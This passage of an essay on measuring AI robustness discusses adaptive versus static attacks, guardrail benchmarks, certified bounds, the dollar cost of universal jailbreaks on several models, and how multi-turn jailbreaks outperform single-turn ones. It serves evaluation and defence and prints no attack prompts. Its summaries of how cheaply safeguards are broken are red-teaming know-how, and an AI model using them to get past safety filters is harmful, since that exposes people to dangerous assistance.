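Once a list of attacks is public, developers can train against it, and their scores may rise even if their models handle other attacks no better. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, compares this to replacing a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet with one that shifts every letter 14 places. The new cipher defeats anyone who still shifts back by 13, but it is no more secure.

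In the running example, suppose A's developer trains on the published F2 prompts and A's F2 score rises from 20 to 80. A's average is now 80 and its worst-family score is 70, so A ranks first on both, and it dominates B. But if an attacker rewords the F2 prompts, A still keeps only 20 inputs, while B, whose developer never trained on the list, still keeps about 55.

Choosing the model with the highest score can pick a weak one even when nobody has tuned a model to the list of attacks. Suppose ten weak models each classify 10 inputs correctly under their worst attack, and a better model classifies 40 correctly. For each weak model, the evaluator has an independent 10% chance of missing the worst attack and recording a score of 60. The chance that at least one weak model outranks the better one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

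Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared guardrails, which are separate models that screen requests for harmful content, on public prompts and on 145 new ones. These are five of them, with accuracy in percent:

| Guardrail | Public prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1 | 41.5 |
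| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9 | 51.0 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2 | 49.7 |

The order almost reverses, but tuning is only one possible explanation. Young wrote the new prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, so they may be harder. The public set also contains hundreds of harmless prompts, while nearly all the new ones are harmful. That difference explains most of the 27.8-point drop for another guardrail, ShieldGemma-9B, which missed about two thirds of the harmful prompts in the public set too. It doesn't explain the drop for Qwen3Guard, which caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts. The two guardrails that did best on the new prompts also blocked about a third of all harmless requests, and blocking that readily makes it easier to catch harmful ones.

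A classifier can also learn the peculiarities of a list without the developer intending it. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained classifiers on 18 datasets to recognise malicious prompts. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, one classifier rated a random malicious prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. On datasets left out of training, the figure fell to 91.2%. No attacker was adapting to the classifier in either test. The classifier had partly learned to recognise the datasets, for instance by the formatting of emails.

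Static attack lists may also stop distinguishing between the best models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* found that adaptive attacks did far better than static ones, and suggests that safety training has largely fixed the well-known weaknesses. Two models could therefore both score near 100% on an old list and still differ greatly under adaptive attack.

### Which claims survive

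| Summary | Claim that survives adaptation | Claim that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | At least one tested family leaves no more than this share of inputs unbroken | The model will withstand this share of attacks |
| Worst-family score | One known family can reduce the model to this score | No single family can push the model below this score |
| Per-input worst case | An attacker with all the tested families can break all the other inputs | The remaining inputs are safe |
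| Rank | A model with a worst-case score of 0 is no more robust than any other | The top model is the most robust |
| Profile | Each tested family can do at least the recorded damage | A model that dominates another is more robust |

Weak attacks raise the average score, as in the MLCommons benchmark, but an adaptive attacker won't use them. The average is still useful for threats that don't adapt.

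The worst-family score is a sound basis for rejecting a model. If a regulator requires at least 40 against every family, A has failed, and no further test can change that. B's pass is provisional, because a better attack could bring its score below 40. The maximin argument for B assumed that F1, F2 and F3 were the attacker's only options. If there is an F4, B is no longer guaranteed to score at least 45, and another model may have the best true worst case.

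The **per-input worst case** is the closest of the three bounds to the true robustness, so it reveals weakness best. It still doesn't settle how the models rank, because a new attack could reduce C's 40 to 0 and leave A's 12 unchanged.

Attacks alone cannot prove that one model ranks above another in robustness. The proof requires a lower bound on the first model's robustness that exceeds an upper bound on the second's, and attacks give only upper bounds. Carlini warns against a common mistake that is worse than ranking models by their upper bounds, which is to compare a new defence's 90% against fixed attacks with an older defence's 10% against adaptive ones.

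A profile gives a separate score for each attack, which shows which known attacks work. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, accepts such tables for diagnosing faults in a defence. But attackers will use whatever works best, so high scores against several attacks don't make up for a low score against another. Reporting the scores separately also adds no information about attacks that nobody ran.

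### Proving a lower bound

A mathematical certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter a classifier's answer. One method limits how fast the classifier's output can change. Suppose there are two labels and the sign of a number f(x) decides between them. If f changes by at most K for each unit of change in the input, then

- smallest change that could alter the label ≥ |f(x)| / K

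With f(x) = 2 and K = 4, for example, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof covers every permitted change. For the same inputs and permitted changes,

- certified accuracy ≤ true worst case ≤ accuracy under any tested attack

A model with a certified accuracy of 44% is more robust than one whose accuracy falls to 30% under attack in the same threat model, and no later attack can reverse that ranking.

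*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this method up to image models with one to two billion parameters, but its proofs cover only changes of limited overall length. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes up to length 0.75. The usual threat model lets an attacker change every value in a picture by up to 8/255, which for CIFAR-10 gives a length of up to about 1.74 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they normally do. The certificate at 0.75 therefore doesn't cover that threat model. At length 2.0, which does cover it, certified accuracy in the same configuration falls to 12.5%.

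Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. In the running example, a proof that A keeps 80 inputs under F1 would not help against F2. A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is right. A classifier that labels every picture "cat" would be certified on all of them. Certified accuracy on a test set avoids this problem because the evaluator knows the correct labels, but a user of the model usually doesn't.

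Certificates for language models are much weaker. Chen and colleagues certified a safety detector based on GPT-4o against replacing about two tokens (words or parts of words) on average, whereas a jailbreak can rewrite the whole request. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, see little hope of principled defences, because there is no natural limit on what an attacker may write and no formal definition of a harmful reply. Their argument is strongest for open-ended harm. The lack of a formal definition is less of an obstacle where someone can state exactly what must not happen, such as a program deleting a file.

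### Evidence short of proof

An evaluator can limit a claim to the effort spent on the test, for example by reporting that expert testers made 300 attempts and all failed. That report stays true whatever attackers do later. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, 300 failures would be good evidence that the chance was below about 1%, because a 1% chance would produce 300 failures in a row only roughly 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But this estimate applies only to attempts like the testers' own. When Chen and colleagues let their search run for 500 steps instead of 100, its success rate rose from 88.0% to 99.3%. Nasr and colleagues contrast such defences with encryption, which can be secure because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. They don't count a defence as secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can beat it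 in a day.

Another approach is to leave an attack family out of the training and test the defence on it. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that rejected 96.44% of attacks on average after training on harmful requests without jailbreaks. Adding two families of jailbreak to the training raised this only to 96.58%. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector for attacks that try to make a model reveal the operator's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was left out of the training in turn, the detector caught 99.98% of attacks on average.

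Such results are better evidence than a high score on familiar attacks, but the sample size is the number of families, not the number of prompts. If half of all new families could beat the detector, it would still detect attacks from all of four randomly chosen families one time in sixteen. The new families may also be closely related to those in the training data. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports near-perfect detection of three types of jailbreak that were left out of training but had relatives in the training data. It concludes that the more distinct a type is, the less likely it is to be detected. An adaptive attacker therefore has good reason to look for types unlike those in the training data.

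### Attackers with limited means

Many real attackers have little time or skill and will never design an attack for one particular model. Goodfellow notes that some can't try many attacks before committing to one, and that a service may ban accounts that experiment. Chen and colleagues say that a defence with nearly 0% robustness in their tests may still be useful, because practical attackers usually know less about the defence than the researchers did. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as one layer of protection, since detectors block some unsophisticated attacks.

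This is a good reason to also test against weaker attackers and report those results separately, but the scores still aren't guarantees. A threat model that allows 100 queries and no access to the model's internals permits fewer attacks, and the evaluator will have tested only some of them.

People who can't adapt an attack themselves can copy one from someone who can. In the earlier mixture of attackers, B was a better choice than A once more than a sixth of them used the most effective family. If 1% of attackers discover that family and another 20% copy it, 21% use it and B is the better choice.

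Keeping the defence secret may help only a little. One of Nasr and colleagues' attacks on MELON succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of how the defence worked, and 95% with full knowledge.

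## Robustness measured by the cost of a successful attack

A model may withstand an attacker who has an hour but not one who has a month. An evaluator can measure this difference by asking how much effort a successful attack takes, instead of how often each attack family succeeds. Cryptographers have long rated ciphers this way, by their work factor, the effort needed to break them.

Money gives every family of attacks the same ratio scale. An evaluator can therefore compare the cost of a rotation with the cost of a role-play prompt, and switching from dollars to euros wouldn't change which is lower. The minimum over families is also easy to interpret, because it is what an attacker who takes the cheapest route will pay.

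Suppose that in the running example one try costs the attacker $4 with F1, $40 with F2 and $9 with F3. The attacker picks a new input at random for each try and stops at the first success. Then

- expected cost of a success = price of one try / probability that a try succeeds

F1 breaks 10 of A's 100 inputs, so a success with F1 costs $4 / 0.10 = $40 on average.

| Model | F1 | F2 | F3 | Cheapest route |
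|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40.00 | $50.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| B | $11.43 | $88.89 | $16.36 | $11.43 |
| C | $6.67 | $66.67 | $36.00 | $6.67 |

A has the lowest worst-family score but is the most expensive model to attack, because the family that defeats it is expensive to use. If a new tool cut the price of F2 to $4, the cheapest successful attack would cost $5.00 for A, $8.89 for B and $6.67 for C. From most to least expensive to attack, the order would then be B, C, A, the same as by worst-family score. The two orders always agree when every family has the same price, so ranking models by worst-family score amounts to assuming equal prices.

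The cheapest tested route is only an upper limit on what an attacker must pay, since an untested family may be cheaper.

### Success as a curve

The calculation is different for an attacker who needs to break one particular input. Every tested family fails on 40 of C's inputs, so the cost of breaking them is unknown and C has no average cost per input. The evaluator can report how many inputs an attacker could break with a given budget for each. If one try shows whether a family breaks an input, $4 pays for trying F1, $13 for F1 and F3, and $53 for all three.

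| Budget per input | A's inputs broken | B's inputs broken | C's inputs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| $13 | 30 to 40 | 75 | 60 |
| $53 | 88 | 85 | 60 |

Model A is the hardest to break on a budget of $4 per input, and model C is the hardest at $53. Because the order changes with the budget, a ranking at any one budget applies only to attackers with roughly that budget.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, drew curves of this kind for ten language models. They measured effort in computing operations, counting the work of the attacked model, the judge and any other model that helps write the attack. Each attack had up to ten queries per request. One summary of a curve is the average computing effort per request at which the attack has succeeded on half of the requests. These are four of the models, in trillions of operations:

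| Model | Gradient-based search | Rewriting by another model | Fixed templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

The average compute needed for a successful attack, taken over the three attacks, is more than ten times higher for the large Qwen2.5 model than for the small one. But an attacker who uses templates needs only 2.8 times as much, so averaging over families can greatly exaggerate an improvement. Even the 2.8-fold increase doesn't show that the larger model is better at refusing, because a larger model needs more operations to answer any query.

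SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. When another model rewrites the prompts, the original resists better at low effort and SafeRL resists better at high effort. Yet SafeRL looks better on both single-number summaries, the effort needed to succeed on half of the requests (44.8 against 31.3) and the attack success rate after ten queries (75% against 98%). An operator who relies on either number could therefore choose the wrong version if its attackers give up early.

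The choice of threshold, half of the requests, also matters. Against one version of Tulu 3, an open model, the template attack reached 50% only at the end of its ten queries, using 52.4 trillion operations. The other two attacks stopped at 31% and 42%. None of the three would have reached a threshold of 55%. Ehghaghi and colleagues record the compute required as infinite in such cases, but this means only that ten queries weren't enough.

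Extra effort often brings diminishing returns. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, one method that refines its prompts step by step succeeded 477 times against Claude Fable 5, and 247 of them came at the first step. An evaluator who stops early may therefore still find most of what the same method would find with more steps, though a different method may do much better.

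Computing effort is a poor unit for comparing attacks when people write them. A template takes few operations to apply, but someone may have spent days inventing it. Comparing it with an automated search requires putting a price on that person's time.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, estimated the cost of a successful attack in dollars. They tested four leading models in July 2026. Their candidate attacks were combinations of mostly public jailbreak techniques. A program assembled 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500.

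A candidate counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber, with 72 requests each. To save money, every candidate was first tried on eight requests per domain, and only the promising ones were tested further.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost of finding one at random |
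|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 are the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Since an attacker needs only one, Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of stopping at the first success. This estimate includes a longer final test and corrects for jailbreaks that are near-copies of each other. In the four domains where they found universal jailbreaks, it ranges from $102 to $206 for Grok and from $307 to $581 for Gemini. An attacker who skips the cheap first test would pay roughly five to eleven times as much.

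The models ranked in the same order under every estimation method, but the domains did not. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. In the estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success, cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four domains, at $206. A developer deciding which domain to fix first would put cyber first under one estimate and last under the other.

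FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires that no known or easily found jailbreak of these kinds reliably produces usable help in the five domains. Other developers already use defences that meet this requirement. Timm and colleagues say that failing the standard shows a model's security is below the state of the art, but passing doesn't show that the model is secure. Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. They expect these attacks to work better against the most robust models but to cost more.

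### When a search finds nothing

The earlier calculation for 300 failed attempts also works for a search like FAR.AI's. If none of 1,000 random candidates is a universal jailbreak, the 95% upper limit on the share of candidates that are universal is about 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.

An upper limit on the share gives a lower limit on the cost. If at most 0.3% of candidates work, an attacker who draws them at random has to test at least 334 on average. Timm and colleagues use the same reasoning. Leaving out the correction for near-copies, their estimate is

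- expected cost = price of one query × queries per candidate × candidates tested before one works

With no successes, the last factor would be infinite, so they calculate it as if the expected number of successes had been 3. The result is $14,200 in each domain.

The $14,200 figure is probably too high for a thrifty attacker. If it rests on the 1,000 random candidates, it implies about $43 to test each one in a single domain. But on Grok, 63 jailbreaks at $58 each come to about $3,700, so FAR.AI spent less than $4 per random candidate across all five domains. The figure is also the same with and without the cheap first test, which greatly reduced the other estimates. It is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, even though the models' prices per query differ. It therefore can't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is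 harder to break.

FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold depends on this figure. The counts alone support a smaller claim. Universal jailbreaks made up 6.3% of random candidates for Grok, 1.8% for Gemini and at most about 0.3% for the other two models, so they were at least about 20 times rarer for those two than for Grok and at least about six times rarer than for Gemini.

FAR.AI's techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so even 0.3% of the combinations is more than 300,000.

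Judge errors could also hide some jailbreaks. In a sample that people labelled, FAR.AI's automated judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures. If it missed successes at that rate for every jailbreak, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to report the required 75%. The judge may miss fewer of the detailed replies that a strong jailbreak produces. The sample included older Anthropic and OpenAI models, but none of their replies was a real success, so the judge's miss rate on models like these is unknown.

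The 477 successes against Claude Fable 5 in *A Red-Team Study* are also consistent with finding no universal jailbreak, because each was a success on a single request. A technique can succeed occasionally without working on three quarters of a domain.

### Whose costs?

The cost of an attack depends on the attacker's tools and skill. The $58 figure is for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else the figures are useful only for comparing models. An expert needs to try far fewer candidates. Against Grok, 77% of expert-guided candidates were universal, compared with 6.3% of random ones.

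A contest run by Gray Swan in November 2026 shows how much attackers differ. Participants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, or about once every 36 messages. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded, so the average describes neither the typical participant nor the best ones. An evaluator could publish separate costs for different attackers, such as a beginner with public tools and an expert with a month to work.

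Some testers measure expert time instead of money. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reports that jailbreaking a model for biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Every system the institute tested could still be broken. To compare these times with the cost of automated attacks, an evaluator would need to choose a wage. At $100 an hour, five hours would cost $500.

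The time and money an attack takes also change. Davies reports that for some models the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, as developers improved their safeguards. Attacking an unchanged model tends to get cheaper, because attackers share what they find. Someone who copies a universal jailbreak pays nothing for the search. The person who found it can spread the cost of the search over many requests. For example, a $278 search followed by 1,000 requests at 10 cents each comes to about 38 cents per request.

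FAR.AI's July prices don't cover newer models such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan tested both in November, but it reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. For chemical misuse, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need on average about 71 attempts against Astra and 18 against Neon. Multiplying these numbers by the price of an attempt would give the cost of a single success, not of a universal jailbreak.

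The risk of being caught also adds to the cost of an attack. Suppose each query costs 10 cents and carries a 1% chance that the provider closes the account, which costs $50 to replace. The expected cost of a query is then 60 cents. An automated search with 1,000 queries costs $600 instead of $100, which is more than paying someone $200 to write a prompt that works within five queries. Leaving out detection can therefore change which family is cheapest. For serious crimes the main risk is prison, and attackers weigh that risk too differently for one dollar figure to represent it.

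*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that if one model refuses attackers, they will probably try others. The relevant cost for a government worried about misuse is therefore the lowest among all capable models, which doesn't rise when the most secure model becomes harder to break. A company that wants to protect its own product still needs to know the cost of attacking the model it uses.

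### Cost and harm

The cost of a jailbreak doesn't measure how much harm it could do, since an expensive jailbreak may enable a disaster while a cheap one may unlock only trivial help. FAR.AI's judge checked whether replies were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which scores harm as well as effort. Two scores describe what the attacker gains: how far the jailbreak takes them beyond their existing tools, and how many kinds of task it works on. The other two describe how easily someone can obtain the technique and turn it into a working attack. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing new gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to obtain and use. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds the software flaw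 Log4Shell. This would have been a serious jailbreak in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but it gives the attacker no advantage now that every scanner detects it.

Anthropic adds the four scores, which again raises the problem of doing arithmetic on ordered categories. It intends each overall level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding would make sense if a one-point increase in any score multiplied the risk by the same factor, but the draft gives no evidence that it does. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a similar rating.

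An evaluator can also keep cost separate from harm and compare it with what the attacker stands to gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. A price of $278 might deter someone who hopes to earn $100 from a scam, but not someone who expects $10,000. It is unlikely to deter a terrorist group, which isn't trying to make a profit.

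## Leaving the scores unaggregated

An average over attack families requires weights, and a cost estimate requires the prices attackers face. An evaluator who knows neither can publish each model's profile (its list of scores by family) and let readers draw their own conclusions.

Readers can then apply their own threat models. In the running example, suppose a company's software blocks every F2 attack before it reaches the model. The company can ignore the F2 column, and A beats B on both of the other families, by 90 to 65 and 70 to 45. A reader who expects only F3 attacks would choose C. The profile also shows A's score of 20 under F2, which isn't visible in its average of 60. Readers can still calculate an average or a worst-family score from the profile, whereas they couldn't work out the family scores from an average alone.

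### Ranking by dominance

Readers can still rank some models from their profiles alone. Model G from the discussion of leximin scored 90, 90 and 45, so it dominates B, which scored 65, 55 and 45. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) study indices such as the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by health, education and standard of living. They prove that one option has at least as high a weighted average as another under every possible weighting exactly when it scores at least as high on every component. If it scores lower on even one component, a weighting that counts only that component reverses the order.

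Dominance uses only the order of the models within each family, so it requires no comparison between families. Majority rule also uses only this order, but it can produce cycles, which are impossible under dominance because if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, then X dominates Z.

The result is a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Among A, B, C and G, the only ranked pair is G above B. This drops Arrow's requirement that the ranking be complete. A buyer can rule out B, but needs some other reason to choose among A, C and G.

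### How often one model dominates another

Suppose the families rank two models independently, each is equally likely to favour either one, and there are no ties. With m families, the first model is ahead on all of them with probability (1/2)^m, and so is the second. Therefore

- probability that one model dominates the other = 2 × (1/2)^m = 2^(1−m)

This is 25% for three families and 0.4% for nine.

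A long leaderboard contains many pairs of models, so some model may still dominate another. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, study random points with independent coordinates, which can stand for models with independent scores. With n models and about 2 log₂ n families, about one model on average dominates another, and with many more families probably none does. For a leaderboard of 186 models, this threshold would be about 15 families, and doubling the number of models would raise it by only two.

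Real families are rarely independent. A model with good general safety training may do better on most of them, and then dominance is more common. As a simple illustration, suppose one of two models is generally stronger and each family independently favours it with probability p. One model dominates with probability p^m + (1 − p)^m:

| Chance that a family favours the stronger model | 3 families | 5 families | 9 families |
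|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 52% | 33% | 13% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 39% |

Foster, McGillivray and Seth, in *Composite Indices*, link the share of pairs that keep their order under every weighting to Kendall's tau, a measure of how far two rankings agree. With two families and no ties, tau is the share of pairs ordered the same way in both families minus the share ordered in opposite ways, so dominance settles (1 + tau)/2 of the pairs. For example, if tau is 0.6, dominance settles 80% of them.

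Gordienko and colleagues cite evidence that benchmark results often reflect a few underlying factors, and sometimes mostly a single one. In that last case, dominance would rank most models, but any sensible summary would rank them in much the same way. The choice of summary matters most when the families of attacks rank models differently, and that is also when dominance leaves the most models unranked.

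Sampling error makes real dominance hard to detect. Suppose model X is truly 5 points better than Y on each of nine families, with scores near 50, and the evaluator tests each model on a separate sample of 100 inputs per family. X scores higher on any one family about 76% of the time, but on all nine only about 8% of the time. With 1,000 inputs per family, X would score higher on all nine about 89% of the time.

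Luck can also make one model appear to dominate another. If two models are equally good on three families, one of them will come out ahead on all three about a quarter of the time. An evaluator can guard against this by requiring a statistically significant lead on every family, though that makes it even easier to miss a model that really does dominate.

### Partial rankings

Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, keep the unranked pairs instead of forcing an order. They compared three optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training, on eight test problems. For each problem, they partially ordered the optimisers by two criteria, the error reached in a fixed time and the time taken to reach a given error. They then calculated how typical each order was of the set, rather than merging the eight orders. The least typical order came from training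 an older kind of network on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest optimiser beat two refinements of it.

A robustness evaluator could do the same, treating domains of harm as the test problems and attack families as the criteria. A domain with an unusual order would be worth investigating separately.

Rodemann and Blocher also used the method to identify an overstatement. The developers of an optimiser called DVC had written that, overall, it did better than its rivals on all but two of 13 problems. But DVC did not dominate a rival called DSSP in the most typical partial order, because DSSP beat it on at least one of the four criteria. The original tables showed several more such cases.

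### Stochastic dominance

A reader who can compare scores across families, and considers the families equally likely, can rank more pairs of models. One model stochastically dominates another if, for every threshold, it reaches that threshold on at least as many families as the other does. The reader can check this by sorting each model's scores and comparing lowest with lowest, middle with middle and highest with highest.

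| Model | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| B | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 75 |
| G | 45 | 90 | 90 |

G scores at least as high as every other model in every column, so it now ranks above A and C as well as B. A reader who accepts the two assumptions should choose G, however much value they put on each score, as long as they consider higher scores better. A, B and C remain unranked among themselves.

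*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance* (Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to several criteria on different types of scale. The method considers every way of assigning values to the results that respects the order on each criterion and, where it is meaningful, the size of the differences. One classifier dominates another if its expected value over the data sets is at least as high under every such assignment.

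They compared eight classifiers on 16 data sets by three measures of prediction quality. When they treated the measures as ordinal, the method ranked only 2 of the 28 pairs. When they also used the size of the differences, gradient boosting ranked above all the other classifiers. The evidence for these rankings was thin. In the basic version of their significance test, no ranking remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A variant that required a tiny minimum difference in value found more evidence for them.

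The method requires scores to be comparable across data sets. If the evaluator treats attack families as the data sets, they must again compare a score on F1 with a score on F2. If families are the criteria and domains of harm are the data sets, the evaluator must instead assume that a score of 60 means the same in biology as in fraud. That assumption may be easier to defend when the attacks and the judge are the same in both domains.

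### Rankings that hold over a range of weights

Sometimes an evaluator has a rough idea of the weights. Foster and colleagues start from an initial set and let a share ε of the total weight move to any component. In the worst case for the leading model, all of that share goes to the family where it trails by most. It keeps its lead if (1 − ε) × lead is at least ε × largest deficit, so

- largest safe ε = lead / (lead + largest deficit)

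Starting from equal weights, the running example gives:

| Comparison | Lead on average | Largest deficit on one family | Largest safe ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 | 35 | 12.5% |
| A over C | 8.3 | 20 | 29% |
| B over C | 3.3 | 30 | 10% |
| G over B | 20 | 0 | 100% |

A's lead over B holds if no more than an eighth of the weight moves. Foster and colleagues applied the measure to the Human Development Index. They found that a significant proportion of all comparisons between countries held under every weighting, but many comparisons among the top ten countries held only for small changes in the weights.

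Seth and McGillivray's *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness* (2018) starts instead with an agreed minimum and maximum weight for each component. Suppose a buyer and an evaluator agree that each family makes up between 25% and 40% of attacks. A then has the highest weighted average under any weights within those limits. B is ahead of C at equal weights, but C is ahead by half a point if the weights are 25%, 35% and 40%. The evaluator can report that A comes first and leave B and C unranked. This test always compares two models under the same weights, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule uses the worst weights for each model separately.

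One can also measure the share of all possible weightings that supports a result. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) extends this measure to count similar rankings as well as identical ones. In the running example, the full order A, B, C holds for about 35% of all possible weightings, while A comes first for about 54%, B for 29% and C for 17%. These shares rest on the assumption that every weighting is equally plausible. If nearly all real attacks are F2, A's 54% is not a good reason to choose A.

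The range of weights has to be agreed before anyone sees the results. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), which deals with visibility in AI-generated answers, warns that choosing weights after seeing the results is another way to select a favourable ranking. An evaluator could make A's lead over B disappear by raising the maximum of the agreed range from 40% to 45%.

### A separate pass mark for each family

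A regulator may only need to know which models are good enough. With a pass mark of 40 on every family, B and C pass and A fails, because its 90 under F1 can't make up for its 20 under F2.

Using the same pass mark of 40 for every family gives the same result as requiring a worst-family score of 40. It also has the same weakness, because 40 may be a demanding score on one family and an easy one on another. Setting a separate mark for each family avoids this. If the regulator requires 60 on F1, 50 on F2 and 40 on F3, only B passes. Changing the scale of one family doesn't change who passes, as long as the regulator converts its mark too, and neither does adding another model to the table. The regulator must still decide what score is acceptable on each family, but not how many points on F1 make up for one on F2.

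A sharp cut-off makes small differences important. C would fail if it lost one more input under F1 or F2. All three models fail if the regulator wants good evidence that the true scores are above 40% and uses the earlier test, which requires at least 49 out of 100. Testing B on about 260 inputs per family would provide that evidence if it still scored 45% on F3. More inputs wouldn't help C if its true score is exactly 40%.

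Pass marks also affect what developers work on. If the pass mark is 40, a developer whose model scores 39 on one family of attacks and 70 on the others has a strong reason to improve the weak score, but little reason to raise it much above 40.

### Single-turn and multi-turn attacks

Recent tests of language models show how much an aggregate can leave out. The attacker sends one prompt in a single-turn attack but continues the conversation in a multi-turn attack, for example by rephrasing a refused request or moving towards it gradually.

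*MultiBreak* (2026), an independent benchmark, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same harmful aims. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and more turns generally raised the success rate. The comparison may favour multi-turn attacks, because it grouped conversations by how many turns a successful jailbreak had needed.

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) report figures for individual commercial models. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so benefits if buyers worry about such attacks. They sent each of 15 models the same 2,006 single-turn prompts and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded against five of the models, so lower is better. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models.

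| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10 | 73.35 | 45.7 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61 | 28.87 | 46.2 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05 | 7.89 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74 | 24.68 | 13.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19 | 11.16 | 6.7 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite have almost the same average but opposite weaknesses. A service that answers one question at a time would do better with Gemini, and one that holds long conversations with Nova Lite.

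Dominance works well here because there are only two columns. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest single-turn rate of the 15 models, and only Nova 2 Lite had a lower multi-turn rate. Claude Opus 4.5 therefore dominates the other 13, which leaves a shortlist of two. Some of these results are close, though, and chance could easily explain the difference between Claude Opus 4.5's multi-turn rate and GPT-5.4 Mini's 12.18%.

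Conley and Chang chose prompts partly for their high success rates, so the figures don't estimate how often real attackers succeed. If the multi-turn and single-turn requests differed in difficulty, that would also change the gap for every model, but it is less likely to explain why the gap was +55 points for Gemini 3 Pro and −35 for Nova Lite. The change in the models' order is therefore better evidence than the size of any one gap.

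"Multi-turn" is also a broad label. *MT-JailBench* (2026) points out that success depends on the number of turns allowed, when the attacker retries, how many strategies the attacker samples and who judges the result. Conley and Chang grouped their multi-turn attacks into five strategies. Average success across all models ranged only from 20% to 30% by strategy, but within each strategy the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. They recommend publishing success rates by strategy with every model release.

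### Objections to publishing profiles

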